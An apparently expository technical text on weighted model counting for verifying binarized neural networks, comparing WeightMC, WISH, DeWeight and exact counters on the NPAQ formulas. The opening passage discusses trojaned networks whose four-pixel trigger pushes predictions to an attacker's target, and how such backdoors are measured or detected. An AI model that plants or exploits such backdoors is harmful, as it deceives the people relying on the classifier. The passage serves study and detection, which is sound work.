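The study doesn't report how often each network assigns static to the target digit when the trigger is absent, which makes it hard to decide between the two readings. NPAQ could count this with the same formula after changing the four fixed pixels, and the difference between the counts would measure the trigger's effect.

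Results for other networks suggest that the baseline could be far from 10%. In *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020) added increasing amounts of random noise to images without a trigger. In networks with a trojan, the noise pushed the predictions towards the attacker's target, often with high confidence. Clean networks reacted much less. These were larger networks with real-valued weights, and the noise was Gaussian, so the effect may not carry over to BNNs. If it does, even a high uniform fraction, such as the 70% in the first row, could arise without the trigger.

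The second reading therefore seems more likely, though the baseline count could change that. Under both readings, the uniform figure is a poor substitute for the test figure.

### When the uniform figure is called the true one

For some tasks, a formula can give the right answer for every input, so a counter can measure a classifier's accuracy over the whole input space. Usman and colleagues trained small neural networks to recognise properties of graphs with four nodes. Each graph is encoded in 16 bits, one for each possible arrow between nodes or from a node to itself, so there are 65,536 graphs. They call the figures over all 65,536 graphs the true performance and say that test figures give a false impression.

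One network classified graphs by whether they were strict orders, in which the arrows rank some nodes above others and never lead back to the start. On the test set, 92% of the graphs it labelled as strict orders were correctly labelled. Of all possible graphs it labelled this way, 5.35% were.

The share of the network's positive labels that are correct falls from 92% on the test set to 5% over all graphs because strict orders make up about half of the test set but only a third of a percent of all graphs. The network's false alarm rate is actually lower over all graphs. The test results match a set of 23 strict orders and 21 other graphs, with two false alarms, or 9.5% of the other graphs. Of all 65,536 graphs, only 219 are strict orders. The network recognises all 219 and raises about 3,870 false alarms, which is 5.9% of the rest. Neither 92% nor 5% can be taken as the share of correct positive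 labels in use without knowing how often the network's inputs will be strict orders.

The mix of classes doesn't explain every gap. *A Study of the Learnability of Relational Properties* (2019) tested decision trees, a simpler kind of classifier, on data that left out most graphs that differ from another graph only in how the nodes are numbered. The training set left out the same kind of graphs. For the antisymmetry property, the tree recognised 99.6% of the positive examples in the test set but only 22% of those in the whole space. When the training data included the renumbered copies, it recognised more than 99.9% in the whole space. Here the count revealed a real weakness, which matters to anyone whose graphs may be numbered arbitrarily.

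A test set can miss violations that counting finds, as happened with the drone network of Usman and colleagues. Each of the network's safety properties applies to a particular region of inputs. In one region, counting found that 26% of inputs violated the property, but none of the 228 test inputs there did. If those 228 are a random sample, the violation rate there under the test distribution is probably below 1.3%. In another region, every input violated the property, but the test set contained no inputs from that region, so testing could not have found the failure. If the 162,096 test inputs are a random sample, though, the probability of that region under the test distribution is probably below 0.002%, so its violations would add at most that much to the overall failure rate.

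## How does WeightMC count with weights, and why does an uneven distribution defeat it?

WeightMC, the approximate weighted counter by Chakraborty and colleagues, takes longer to run as the tilt grows. The tilt is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest among the violating inputs, and it can be extremely large for images or census records.

### Literal weights and tilt

Dudek, Fried and Meel (2020) note in *Taming Discrete Integration via the Boon of Dimensionality* that literal weights, which treat the bits as independent coin flips, are another way to write a log-linear model. In such a model, the weight of an input x is proportional to exp(θ1·x1 + … + θn·xn). If bit i is on with probability p_i, the coefficient θi is ln(p_i / (1 − p_i)), which is zero for a fair bit.

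With literal weights, an engineer can bound the tilt without knowing the violation set V by dividing each bit's larger weight by its smaller one and multiplying the ratios. A pixel lit with probability 0.2 contributes a factor of 4. The bound therefore grows exponentially with the number of bits. For 100 equally biased pixels, it stays at or below 3 only if each pixel is lit with a probability between 0.497 and 0.503.

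### One run of WeightMC

WeightMC treats the weight function as a black box, so it can use any program that computes a weight between 0 and 1, even if the pixels depend on one another. A weight of 0 would make the tilt infinite, so constraints must exclude impossible inputs beforehand. The user also supplies r, an upper bound on the tilt.

1. A satisfiability solver lists violating inputs one at a time, and the counter adds up their weights. After each find, an extra clause stops the solver from returning the same input again.
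2. The counter keeps a running estimate of the largest weight, which is r times the smallest weight it has seen. If r is a true bound, no violating input can weigh more than this.
3. The counter divides the total by this estimate to get a scaled weight. If the solver runs out of inputs while the scaled weight is still at or below a threshold called the pivot, the total is exact and the run ends.
4. Otherwise, the counter adds one random XOR constraint and lists the inputs that satisfy it. If their scaled weight is still above the pivot, it tries two new constraints, then three, and so on. It stops when the scaled weight of the remaining cell is above zero and no higher than the pivot.
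5. If that takes i constraints, the estimate is the weight of the cell times 2^i.

Chakraborty and colleagues call the listing routine in the first three steps BoundedWeightSAT. (Their pseudocode multiplies by 2^(i−1) in the last step, which would halve every such estimate. Their proof uses 2^i.)

The pivot is 2 × ⌈e^(3/2) × (1 + 1/ε)²⌉, which is 46 at ε = 0.8. WeightMC repeats the run ⌈35 × log2(3/δ)⌉ times, or 137 times at δ = 0.2, discards runs that found no suitable cell, and reports the median of the rest. If all weights are equal and r is 1, the scaled weight is the number of inputs in the cell, and the method is essentially ApproxMC.

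Chakraborty and colleagues prove two theorems about WeightMC. The first is the usual (ε, δ) guarantee, here for W(F) and for ε below 1. The second is that the running time is polynomial in the size of the formula, 1/ε, log(1/δ) and r, if each call to the solver counts as one step. The running time depends on r because the counter lists inputs one by one, and each adds at least 1/r to the scaled weight, so it may need to list about 46r inputs to establish that a cell is too heavy. Since the user supplies r as a bound on the tilt, a loose bound can take as much time as a tilt that is really that large.

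### Why a heavy input is a problem

The scaling in the third step keeps the weight of a random cell predictable. After i constraints, each violating input lands in the chosen cell with probability 2^−i, so the expected weight of the cell is μ = W(F) / 2^i. Any two inputs land there independently of each other, so their variances add up:

variance = the sum of w(σ)² × 2^−i × (1 − 2^−i) over V ≤ w_max × μ.

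The last step holds because w(σ)² is at most w_max × w(σ). Therefore the standard deviation of the cell's weight, as a fraction of μ, is at most √(w_max / μ). A cell gives a reliable estimate if its expected weight is many times the weight of the heaviest input.

The proof of ApproxMC also requires the variance of the number of solutions in a cell to be no larger than the mean, as Lei, Takisaka and colleagues (2025) state in *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting*. Weighted cells meet this requirement once the counter has divided every weight by w_max.

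At ε = 0.8, WeightMC is designed to reach a cell with an expected weight of 23 times w_max, which is half the pivot. The standard deviation of the cell's weight is then at most 21% of the mean. On the low side, the tolerance allows an error of 44%, since 1/1.8 is 0.56. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of a larger error than that is at most about 0.22. Even counting runs that don't stop at a suitable cell, each run succeeds with probability above 0.6, and the median of 137 runs is within the tolerance with the guaranteed probability.

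A cell of this weight might contain 23 heavy inputs or 23r light ones. Listing the light ones is slow when r is large, but a user who sets r too low gets a wrong answer without any warning. Suppose V contains 2^20 light inputs with a total probability of 0.0001 and one heavy input with probability 0.01. The true probability of a violation is 0.0101, and the tilt is about 10^8.

With r set to 3, WeightMC calculates from the light inputs that no input weighs more than about 3 × 10^-10. Any cell that contains the heavy input then has a scaled weight in the tens of millions, so WeightMC rejects it and adds more constraints. Every estimate therefore comes from cells without the heavy input and is close to 0.0001, about a hundredth of the true value. With r set to the true tilt, the scaled weight of the whole of V is only 1.01, so WeightMC never adds constraints and lists all 1,048,577 violating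 inputs one by one.

A camera that often delivers the same black frame would produce just such a heavy input.

### Experiments at a tilt of 3

Chakraborty and colleagues tested WeightMC on formulas from circuits, program analysis, planning and probabilistic inference, with tolerance ε = 0.8, δ = 0.2 and r = 3. WeightMC handled formulas with up to about 64,000 variables. The largest took 25 minutes, while one with 4,768 variables took 15 hours. An exact weighted counter, the SDD package, was usually faster on small formulas but ran out of time or memory on every listed formula with more than 1,000 variables. Where exact answers were available, WeightMC's relative error was 0.036, far below the tolerance.

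WeightMC places its XOR constraints only on an independent support, a subset of the 64,000 variables that determines all the others, much as the input bits of a BNN determine its hidden neurons. The NPAQ formulas have around 100,000 variables but at most 100 in the sampling set, so size alone would not rule WeightMC out.

The weights in these experiments were very mild. To get a tilt of at most 3, Chakraborty and colleagues picked 15 variables at random, or 1% of the variables in larger formulas, and gave each the same slight bias. With 15 variables, the two values of each biased variable had probabilities of 0.518 and 0.482. All other variables were unbiased.

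At such a low tilt, weighted counting adds little to ordinary counting. W(F) lies between |V| times the smallest weight and |V| times the largest, so multiplying an ordinary count by the weight of any violating input gives W(F) to within a factor of 3, apart from the error in the count. WeightMC narrows that factor to its tolerance of 1.8 and is much more accurate in practice. But a user who needs weights because some inputs are thousands of times more likely than others needs a much larger r.

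In a separate experiment, the running time grew roughly in proportion to r. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that a small tilt is reasonable in some applications, such as diagnosis with probabilities that human experts estimated. In those applications, a large tilt would mean that two explanations both fit the evidence although one is overwhelmingly more likely, which they consider improbable. The argument doesn't apply to a classifier whose violation set can contain both a clean digit and static.

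### The tilt of network inputs

The table shows the largest possible tilt for several input models with literal weights. The last column shows the most solver calls WeightMC might need for a single cell at ε = 0.8 if r equals this tilt.

| Input model | Largest possible tilt | Solver calls per cell |
|---|---|---|
| All bits fair | 1 | 47 |
| WeightMC's experiments | 3 | 139 |
| 100 pixels, each lit with probability 0.45 | 5.2 × 10^8 | 2.4 × 10^10 |
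| 66 bits, each on with probability 2/3 | 2^66, or 7.4 × 10^19 | 3.4 × 10^21 |
| 100 pixels, each lit with probability 0.2 | 2^200, or 1.6 × 10^60 | 7.4 × 10^61 |

In the last two rows, the number of calls exceeds the number of possible inputs. WeightMC may then have to list every violating input, which approximate counting is meant to avoid. Even the case in the third row is infeasible, although its pixels are nearly fair.

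Dudek and colleagues considered WeightMC for the NPAQ formulas and ruled it out for this reason. When each input bit is on with probability 2/3, a formula with n input bits has a tilt bound of 2^n, and n is at least 66 in these formulas.

This reasoning is strong for the fairness and trojan formulas but weaker for the 960 robustness formulas, which permit only images within a few flipped pixels of a test image. If at most five pixels may be flipped, any two permitted images differ in at most ten pixels. With pixel weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the weights of the two images then differ by a factor of at most 2^10, or 1,024, and a cell takes at most about 47,000 solver calls. That is slow but perhaps feasible for easy formulas. If pixels are lit with probability 0.2, the factor is 4^10 and the maximum rises to about 48 million calls.

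A better input model than independent pixels wouldn't remove the problem. If a distribution gives 99.4% of the probability to the 0.004% of images with at most 30 lit pixels, the average image in this group is about four million times as likely as the average image outside it. A violation set that includes typical images from both groups therefore has a tilt in the millions at least, whatever formula produces the weights. This makes WeightMC slow whenever the input model separates realistic inputs from static, as an engineer would want it to.

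### Counting in slices of similar weight

If the weight function is a known formula rather than a black box, the engineer can divide V into slices within which the weights are nearly equal. Chakraborty and colleagues describe this method, PartitionedWeightMC, in the same paper. The first slice contains inputs with weights between half the maximum and the maximum, the second those between a quarter and a half, and so on. The tilt within each slice is at most 2, so WeightMC can count each one efficiently, and the sum of the results is W(F). The number of slices grows with the logarithm of the overall tilt.

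For 100 pixels lit with probability 0.2, a tilt of 2^200 requires 201 slices. Each additional lit pixel divides the weight by four, so every second slice is empty, and the other 101 each contain the images with a particular number of lit pixels. Keeping the overall failure probability at 0.2 means limiting each slice's failure probability to about 0.001, which takes 405 runs per slice instead of 137. The 101 slices therefore need about 41,000 runs in total.

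The engineer can avoid most of this work by accepting a small absolute error. Omitting images with more than 30 lit pixels lowers the result by at most 0.6 percentage points and leaves only 31 slices to count.

The harder part is finding a solver that can handle the requirement that the weight lie in this range together with the random XOR constraints. Taking logarithms of the literal weights turns the range requirement into a pseudo-Boolean constraint, a limit on a weighted sum of bits. In 2014, Chakraborty and colleagues knew of no pseudo-Boolean solver with special support for XOR constraints, and they left experiments with PartitionedWeightMC for later.

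Pote, Joshi and Meel (2019), in *Phase Transition Behavior of Cardinality and XOR Constraints*, show how hard it can be to solve cardinality and XOR constraints together, even without a neural network in the formula. They added random XOR constraints to a single condition, that at most k of n variables are on, with n ranging from 50 to 300. The experiments used more than 80,000 hours of processor time. Most formulas took about two seconds, but others exceeded the 2,000-second limit, and the region of hard formulas grew with n.

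The hard formulas were close to the point at which the XOR constraints eliminate the last solutions. If a condition has 2^m solutions, this happens at about m constraints. A counter works near this point because it adds constraints until few solutions remain. For example, about 2^69 images have at most 20 of 100 pixels lit, and 64 constraints reduce them to a cell of about 40, five constraints short of that point. Three ways of translating the condition into clauses gave similar results. The hard region became much smaller when the solver always tried "off" before "on", which suggests that part of the difficulty lies in how solvers search.

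### Asking for the heaviest input

WISH avoids the tilt altogether by using an optimiser in place of a satisfiability solver. Ermon, Gomes and colleagues (2013), in *Taming the Curse of Dimensionality*, start from the observation that a few weights are enough to estimate the whole sum. Rank all inputs from heaviest to lightest, with a weight of 0 for inputs outside V, and let b_i be the weight at rank 2^i. The inputs between ranks 2^i and 2^(i+1) all weigh between b_(i+1) and b_i. Adding up the lower limits gives

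b_0 + b_1 + 2·b_2 + 4·b_3 + … + 2^(n−1)·b_n,

and W(F) lies between this sum and twice this sum, however uneven the weights are.

To estimate b_i, WISH adds i random XOR constraints and uses the optimiser to find the heaviest input that satisfies them. About one input in 2^i satisfies the constraints, so the heaviest of these probably has a rank near 2^i. WISH repeats this with new constraints and takes the median. The range of the weights affects neither the number of optimiser calls nor the guarantee.

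However, WISH only guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, a result within a factor of 16 of the truth, so a true violation probability of 1% could come out as anything from 0.06% to 16%. Ermon and colleagues show that running WISH on several copies of the problem at once tightens this factor, but reducing it from 16 to 1.8 takes five copies, which turns 100 input bits into 500. Even for a single copy, the constants in the theorem require about 178,000 optimisation problems at n = 100 and δ = 0.2.

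Each of these problems is also harder than a satisfiability problem, because the optimiser has to prove that no heavier input exists. Ermon and colleagues used a cluster of 642 cores with a limit of eight hours, and solved all the optimisation problems for statistical models of up to 60 variables in which every variable interacts with every other. On 10 × 10 grids, which have as many variables as NPAQ's images, they could not solve every problem to optimality within a limit of 15 minutes. The estimates were still mostly accurate, but without optimal solutions WISH guarantees only an approximate lower bound. A safety check needs an upper bound on the violation probability, because a low estimate could simply mean that the optimiser ran out of time.

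Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019) later reduced the number of calls in *Towards Efficient Discrete Integration via Adaptive Quantile Queries*. Their version, AdaWISH, skips a rank when the weights on either side of it are already close. On problems from an inference competition, it saved a median of 81.5% of the calls with estimates of the same quality, but the remaining calls are as hard as before. They also remark that the tilt can be impractically large in typical applications, including these competition problems.

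de Colnet and Meel (2019), in *Dual Hashing-based Algorithms for Discrete Integration*, improve the analysis of WISH so that the result is within a factor of about 2.8 instead of 16. They also derive a mirror image of it, SWITCH. Where WISH fixes a rank and looks for the weight, SWITCH fixes a weight and counts the inputs that are at least as heavy. It does this for the thresholds 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and combines the counts into an estimate with the same factor of 2.8.

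If a weight takes p binary digits to write, WISH needs on the order of n·log(p)·log(n/δ) solver calls, and SWITCH needs p·log(n)·log(p/δ). The better choice depends on whether there are more input bits or more digits. For 100 pixels lit with probability 0.2, the lightest image weighs about 2^−232, so p is at least 233 and SWITCH needs roughly twice as many calls as WISH. SWITCH's calls also combine a pseudo-Boolean constraint with XOR constraints, as in PartitionedWeightMC. De Colnet and Meel do not compare the two methods experimentally, and they say that solvers for either kind of call were still at a very early stage.

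Dudek and colleagues tried WISH, with an optimiser called MaxHS, on the 930 NPAQ formulas left after they discarded those without solutions. It solved none of them within eight hours under either of two choices of weights.

### Have newer solvers changed this?

Solvers for both kinds of call appeared in 2021. *Gaussian Elimination meets Maximum Satisfiability* (Soos and Meel, 2021) presents an optimiser that directly supports XOR constraints, which WISH needs. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, it solved 6,120 of 9,628 problems from physics and network reliability, compared with 5,473 for MaxHS. This 12% gain is modest given that WISH failed completely on the NPAQ formulas.

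The progress on slicing is more relevant to neural networks. Yang and Meel (2021), in *Engineering an Efficient PB-XOR Solver*, combined a pseudo-Boolean solver with efficient handling of XOR constraints and used it to count property violations in BNNs. Their counter solved 912 of 1,076 benchmarks, while ordinary ApproxMC solved 802. They see ample room to improve how the pseudo-Boolean and XOR constraints work together.

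These were unweighted counts, so they don't show that PartitionedWeightMC would work on such networks. But when all pixels have the same bias, each slice needs only an unweighted count. The engineer adds the condition that exactly k pixels are lit, counts the violations, and multiplies by 0.2^k × 0.8^(100−k). The 2025 counter of Yang, Tan and colleagues handles "at least k" conditions directly, so in principle it could count the 31 slices of the earlier example one by one. It might take too long, because Pote and colleagues found some combinations of such conditions with XOR constraints hard. Pixels with many different biases would need general pseudo-Boolean constraints and could produce many more distinct weights.

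Ordinary counters have also continued to improve. Lei and colleagues made the sixth version of ApproxMC between 1.65 and 2.46 times faster just by choosing better internal parameters. WeightMC does not benefit directly, but Dudek and colleagues' tool DeWeight does, because it converts the weights into extra solutions and uses ApproxMC for the counting.

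## How can weights be turned into extra solutions for an ordinary counter?

An ordinary counter adds one for every solution. To make one input weigh twice as much as another, an engineer can change the formula so that the heavier input has two solutions and the lighter one has one. An ordinary counter can then count the solutions, and dividing the result by a known constant gives the weighted count. DeWeight, a tool by Dudek and colleagues, does this for any formula with literal weights, which treat the input bits as independent.

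### A formula with exactly k solutions

If an engineer adds m unconstrained helper bits to a formula, each old solution becomes 2^m solutions, one for each setting of the new bits. To turn an old solution into k solutions instead, the engineer adds a condition that exactly k of the 2^m settings satisfy.

A chain formula is a condition of this kind, and anyone can read it off the binary digits of k. For k = 10 and m = 4, the digits are 1010. The last 1 is in third place, so the formula uses the bits a1, a2 and a3 and leaves a4 free. Each digit before the last 1 determines how its bit connects to the rest. A 1 means "or" and a 0 means "and", which gives

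a1 ∨ (a2 ∧ a3).

Eight of the 16 settings have a1 on. If a1 is off, a2 and a3 must both be on while a4 can take either value, which adds two more settings for a total of 10.

The method works for every k because each connector adds one binary digit to the share of settings that satisfy the formula. The innermost bit, a3, is on in half of all settings. Joining a2 with "and" halves this share to 1/4. Joining a1 with "or" halves it again, to 1/8, and adds the 1/2 of settings in which a1 is on. The result is 5/8, or 0.101 in binary, and 5/8 of 16 is 10.

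A chain formula grows with the number of digits in k, so even a large k needs only a short formula. Written as a list of "and" terms joined by "or", a chain formula can have about log2 k terms. In *CNFs and DNFs with Exactly k Solutions*, Chandran, Gajjala and Meel (2025) prove that on the order of √(log k) × log log k terms are always enough, and that some values of k need at least on the order of log log k. Shorter formulas would hardly speed up counting for weights with two or three decimal places, because a chain for these has at most ten terms.

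### From weights to solutions

Chakraborty, Fried, Meel and Vardi used chain formulas for weighted counting in 2015, in *From Weighted to Unweighted Model Counting*. If an input bit x is on with probability k/2^m, their method adds m helper bits and the condition

x ↔ φ(k, m),

where φ(k, m) is the chain formula with k solutions on m bits. The chain is true for k settings of the helper bits and false for the other 2^m − k, so these are the numbers of solutions with x on and with x off. A bit with probability 10/16 gets ten solutions when it is on and six when it is off. Each biased bit has its own helper bits, and dividing the final count by the product of all the 2^m gives W(F).

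This only works if every denominator is a power of two. Probabilities such as 1/3 or 0.2 have to be rounded first.

DeWeight removes this restriction by using one chain for "on" and another for "off". If x is on with probability p/q, the added condition is

(x → φ(p, m)) ∧ (¬x → φ(q − p, m)).

Now x has p solutions when it is on and q − p when it is off, which makes q in total. Both chains can use the same helper bits, because x is never on and off at once. There only have to be enough helper bits for the larger of the two numbers:

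m = ⌈log2 max(p, q − p)⌉.

If either number is exactly 2^m, every setting of the helper bits qualifies and that chain is unnecessary.

Let F′ be the formula after this change to every biased bit. Dudek and colleagues prove that

W(F) = |F′| / (q1 × q2 × … × qn),

where |F′| is the plain count of F′ and q1 to qn are the denominators. The equation is exact, so an estimate of |F′| with an (ε, δ) guarantee becomes an estimate of W(F) with the same guarantee.

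| Probability of being on | Fraction | Solutions when on / off | Helper bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| 0.667 | 2/3 | 2 / 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1/5 | 1 / 4 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 9/20 | 9 / 11 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9/10 | 9 / 1 | 4 |
| 0.137 | 137/1000 | 137 / 863 | 10 |

The number of helper bits depends on how complicated the fraction is, so a nearly fair bit can need more of them than a strongly biased one. A pixel lit with probability 0.45 needs twice as many as one lit with probability 0.2.

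For 100 pixels, each lit with probability 0.2, the tilt can be up to 2^200, which rules out WeightMC, but DeWeight only has to add 200 helper bits. These bits must be included in the sampling set so that their different settings count as different solutions, which means the counter works with 300 bits instead of 100. The number of solver calls grows only with the logarithm of the total number of bits, although each call may become harder.

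### The three-input network at 2/3

In the three-input network from the first section, only the pattern (0,1,1) breaks the rule, so the uniform fraction is 1/8.

Suppose instead that each input is on with probability 2/3. Each needs one helper bit. When the input is on, both values of the helper bit are allowed, and when it is off, the helper bit must be on. A single clause per input expresses this:

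(x1 ∨ a1), (x2 ∨ a2), (x3 ∨ a3).

Every input that is on doubles the number of solutions.

| Inputs on | Patterns | Solutions per pattern | Solutions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The total number of solutions is 27, or 3 × 3 × 3. In the violating pattern, a1 must be on while a2 and a3 are free, so the pattern has four solutions. The probability of a violation is therefore 4/27, about 14.8%, which agrees with the direct calculation 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3. The divisor is 27 because the three clauses exclude 37 of the 64 possible assignments of the six bits.

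### Small rounding errors multiply

With two helper bits per input, the 2015 method has to round 2/3 up to 3/4, so the 1/3 for "off" becomes 1/4. The resulting error is harmless in the three-input network, where the answer changes from 14.8% to 14.1%, but it can be huge in a larger network.

Rounding multiplies an input's weight by 9/8 for each bit that is on and by 3/4 for each bit that is off. For NPAQ's 66-bit census records, the total effect on each record depends on how many bits are on.

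| Bits on, out of 66 | Error in the input's weight |
|---|---|
| 66 | about 2,400 times too high |
| 44, the average at probability 2/3 | 3.1 times too low |
| 33, the average at probability 1/2 | about 270 times too low |
| 0 | 1.76 × 10^8 times too low |

The last figure is (4/3)^66. Unless the inputs in the violation set V are known, a tool can guarantee its result only to within this worst-case factor. Dudek and colleagues report the same number as the smallest extra error of the rounding method on the NPAQ formulas, which all have at least 66 input bits. Combined with the counter's own tolerance, this guarantees the result only to within a factor of about 317 million.

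Finer rounding reduces the error only slowly. With six helper bits per weight, the closest approximation to 1/3 is 21/64, and the worst-case error over 66 bits is still a factor of 2.8. This takes 396 helper bits, whereas DeWeight is exact with 66. A 1% error in each of 100 weights can compound to a factor of 1.01^100, or about 2.7, which exceeds the counter's usual tolerance of 1.8.

DeWeight may also need to round weights that have many digits. Dudek and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds the closest fraction for a given number of helper bits. It uses a property of Farey sequences, which list all fractions up to a given denominator in order of size: adding the numerators and the denominators of two neighbours gives a fraction between them.

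For example, 4/25, or 0.16, needs five helper bits. To find the best fraction with three, the algorithm starts from 0/1 and 1/1 and combines them into 1/2. This is too high, so 1/2 replaces 1/1 as the upper limit. The next combinations, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, are also too high, and each becomes the new upper limit in turn. The next, 1/7, is too low and becomes the lower limit. Combining 1/7 and 1/6 gives 2/13, which would need four helper bits because 13 − 2 is more than 8, so the algorithm stops and returns the closer of its two limits, 1/6.

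The closest fraction to 0.16 with a denominator of 8 is 1/8. For 100 pixels, each lit with probability 0.16, using 1/8 could make the result wrong by a factor of 5 × 10^10. Using 1/6 limits the error to a factor of about 59, which is still too large for most purposes. The experiments with DeWeight did not use this algorithm.

### Results on the NPAQ formulas

Dudek and colleagues tested DeWeight on the 930 NPAQ formulas that have solutions, with the usual tolerance settings and a limit of eight hours and 4 GB of memory per formula. They compared it with their own implementation of the 2015 method, which rounds the weights.

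| Probability of each input bit being on | Solved by DeWeight | Solved by the rounding method |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 for every bit | 622 | 489 |
| Random: 0.1, 0.2, … or 0.9 | 394 | 108 |

At a weight of 2/3, DeWeight adds one helper bit per input bit, while the rounding method adds two. When Dudek and colleagues let the rounding method use three, it ran out of time on every formula. With random weights, DeWeight adds slightly more helper bits than the rounding method, 2.44 against 2.11 on average, but still solves over three times as many formulas. Dudek and colleagues suspect that DeWeight's chains are easier for the satisfiability solver, which takes up over 99% of the counting time. They did not test this.

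GANAK, an exact counter, and WISH solved none of the formulas in either experiment. DSharp, also an exact tool, did better. It first compiles the formula into a form that makes counting easy, and this step takes most of its time. Dudek and colleagues conclude that DeWeight was significantly faster than all its competitors when the weights were 2/3. The comparison is less clear for complicated weights, because DSharp's compilation does not depend on the weights, while DeWeight solved 37% fewer formulas when the weights changed from 2/3 to random tenths.

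Weights make the task considerably harder for DeWeight. It solved 67% and 42% of its weighted formulas, while NPAQ, with a longer time limit, solved nearly all of its unweighted ones.

The formulas DeWeight solved were probably all about robustness. Robustness formulas make up about 835 of the 930 and cover only images close to a test image. If each pixel is lit with probability 2/3, a digit with 15 lit pixels has a probability of about 6 × 10^-44, and the images around it are almost as unlikely. Dudek and colleagues plot their estimates on scales whose highest marks are 10^-29 and 10^-22. A fairness or trojan formula would normally have a far higher probability, because it covers most of the input space. So these experiments don't seem to show that DeWeight can handle questions about the whole input space, where the choice of distribution matters most.

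Each of these tiny numbers is the probability that a random image both lies near the test image and violates the property. The violation rate among nearby images is this probability divided by the total weight of all nearby images.

None of the weights came from data. Dudek and colleagues chose 2/3 as the best case for their tool, because it needs only one helper bit, and drew the other weights at random. At 2/3, an average image has 67 of its 100 pixels lit, far more than a real digit. The experiments measure how fast the tools are, but their estimates don't show how often a network would fail on handwritten digits or census records, which would require weights fitted to such data.

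According to Dudek and colleagues, DeWeight works well only if the original sampling set has at most about 100 bits and the weights have at most about three decimal places. The first limit rules out full-size MNIST images, which have 784 pixels. The second may be optimistic, since the experiments stop at one decimal place. Three decimal places can take ten helper bits per pixel, or 1,000 for an image of 100 pixels.

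### Compiling once for many weightings

DeWeight has to build a new formula and count again whenever the weights change, so an engineer comparing many input models would be better off with a compiled formula if the network is small enough to compile.

Compilers such as DSharp produce a form called d-DNNF, which has two useful properties. The parts of every "and" share no variables, so their probabilities multiply. The parts of every "or" can't be true together, so their probabilities add. For the neuron that needs at least two of three inputs, one such form is

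(x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ (¬x2 ∧ x3))) ∨ (¬x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3).

If each input is on with probability p, replacing "and" by multiplication and "or" by addition gives

p × (p + (1 − p) × p) + (1 − p) × p × p.

This is 0.5 when p is 1/2, 0.741 when p is 2/3 and 0.104 when p is 0.2. A different probability for each input would work just as well. The number of operations is proportional to the size of the compiled formula, so compilation takes most of the computation, and the engineer does it only once. The engineer can then vary each input's probability with little further computation to find out which ones affect the violation rate. However, the compiled formula may be far larger than the original, and some networks will be too complex to compile.

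Decision diagrams translate directly into this form. The tool by Zhang and colleagues builds them for BNNs with up to 200 hidden neurons and four internal blocks. The tool doesn't have to encode the whole network again when an engineer asks about a different region of inputs. Zhang and colleagues use the diagrams for plain counts, but one more pass of arithmetic over the same diagram would give a weighted count for the region it covers.

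Formulas in clause form also need projection onto the input bits. In 2020, Dudek and colleagues ruled out two leading compilers, c2d and D4, because neither supported projection efficiently. *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023* (Fichte and Hecher, 2024) lists both among the tools that can combine weights with projection, along with a counter called GPMC. The annual competition added a track for this combination in 2022. The track had two entries that year and four in 2023.

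The track for weights without projection had between five and seven entries a year. The counter SharpSAT-TD won it all three times, solving 90, 75 and 75 of the 100 test formulas. Nobody submitted new weighted formulas in those years, so the organisers added random weights to unweighted ones, as Dudek and colleagues did in one of their experiments. The results therefore show that weighted counters have become fast and reliable on artificial weights, but they provide less evidence about weights from real applications.

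For BNNs, the best evidence on exact counters comes from unweighted tests. Yang and colleagues ran Ganak, a counter that is exact except for a small chance of error, on all 960 robustness formulas with a limit of 5,000 seconds. It solved 424, a little over half as many as ApproxMC. Since 125 of the 960 formulas have no solutions, at least 299 of the 424 had a count above zero. Weights mainly change an exact counter's arithmetic, not its search, so Ganak should be able to compute weighted counts for many of these formulas too. In 2020, however, it solved none of the weighted formulas in eight hours. Improvements to the software may explain the difference, or the earlier version may have handled weights badly. Running a current version on the weighted formulas would settle this.

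Exact counters are still improving. In *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter*, Soos and Meel (2025) report that Ganak 2 solved 1,121 of 1,600 competition formulas within an hour each, 89 more than the best earlier approach. In *gDMC*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) spread an exact counter's work over many processors, and the speed rises almost in proportion to the number used. Neither result is specific to neural networks.

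### How accurate is the arithmetic?

A weighted count can involve over a billion additions and multiplications, each with its own rounding error. Although rounding the weights can ruin a result, Bryant (2025) proves in *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting* that rounding the intermediate numbers does not, provided no weight is negative. With standard double-precision numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits, the result has at least eight correct digits for compiled formulas with up to ten million variables. Probabilities are never negative, so this applies to every input model expressed as literal weights.

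Changing 1/3 to 1/4 is an error of 25%, while double-precision arithmetic is off by about one part in 10^16 at each step. Even after many steps, the total error from the arithmetic remains small.

The bound assumes that no number is too large or too small to store, but this is often false in ordinary double precision. Numbers much below 10^-308, for example, are replaced with zero. Bryant computed weighted counts for 1,000 combinations of formulas and random weights. Of these, 628 failed, 419 because a number became too large and 209 because one became too small.

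With probabilities as weights, only the second kind of failure can occur. Suppose each pixel of a 784-pixel image is lit with probability 0.2, and the only violating image has 500 lit pixels. That image has a probability of about 10^-377, which the program would report as exactly zero. The error is negligible as a probability, but a safety engineer who took the zero as proof that V is empty would wrongly conclude that the network is safe under every distribution. Bryant's remedy is to store a separate 64-bit exponent with each number, which extends the range far beyond what a weighted count needs.

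Other tools may be less precise. Xu and colleagues note that an earlier distributed counter, DMC, adds up its results in double precision and loses digits when counts are large. According to Bryant, the organisers of the 2020 model counting competition accepted answers within 10% of the correct value. They later tightened the margin to 0.1%.

### Do certified counts cover weights?

Yang and colleagues' 2025 certified counter for BNNs does not accept weights. Its input format covers clauses, XOR constraints and "at least k" constraints for neurons. The certificate lets an independent program check that the counter followed its algorithm, but not that its random choices were good enough. While developing the checks, Yang and colleagues found a bug in their own solver that had led to incorrect deductions about neurons and that ordinary testing could easily have missed.

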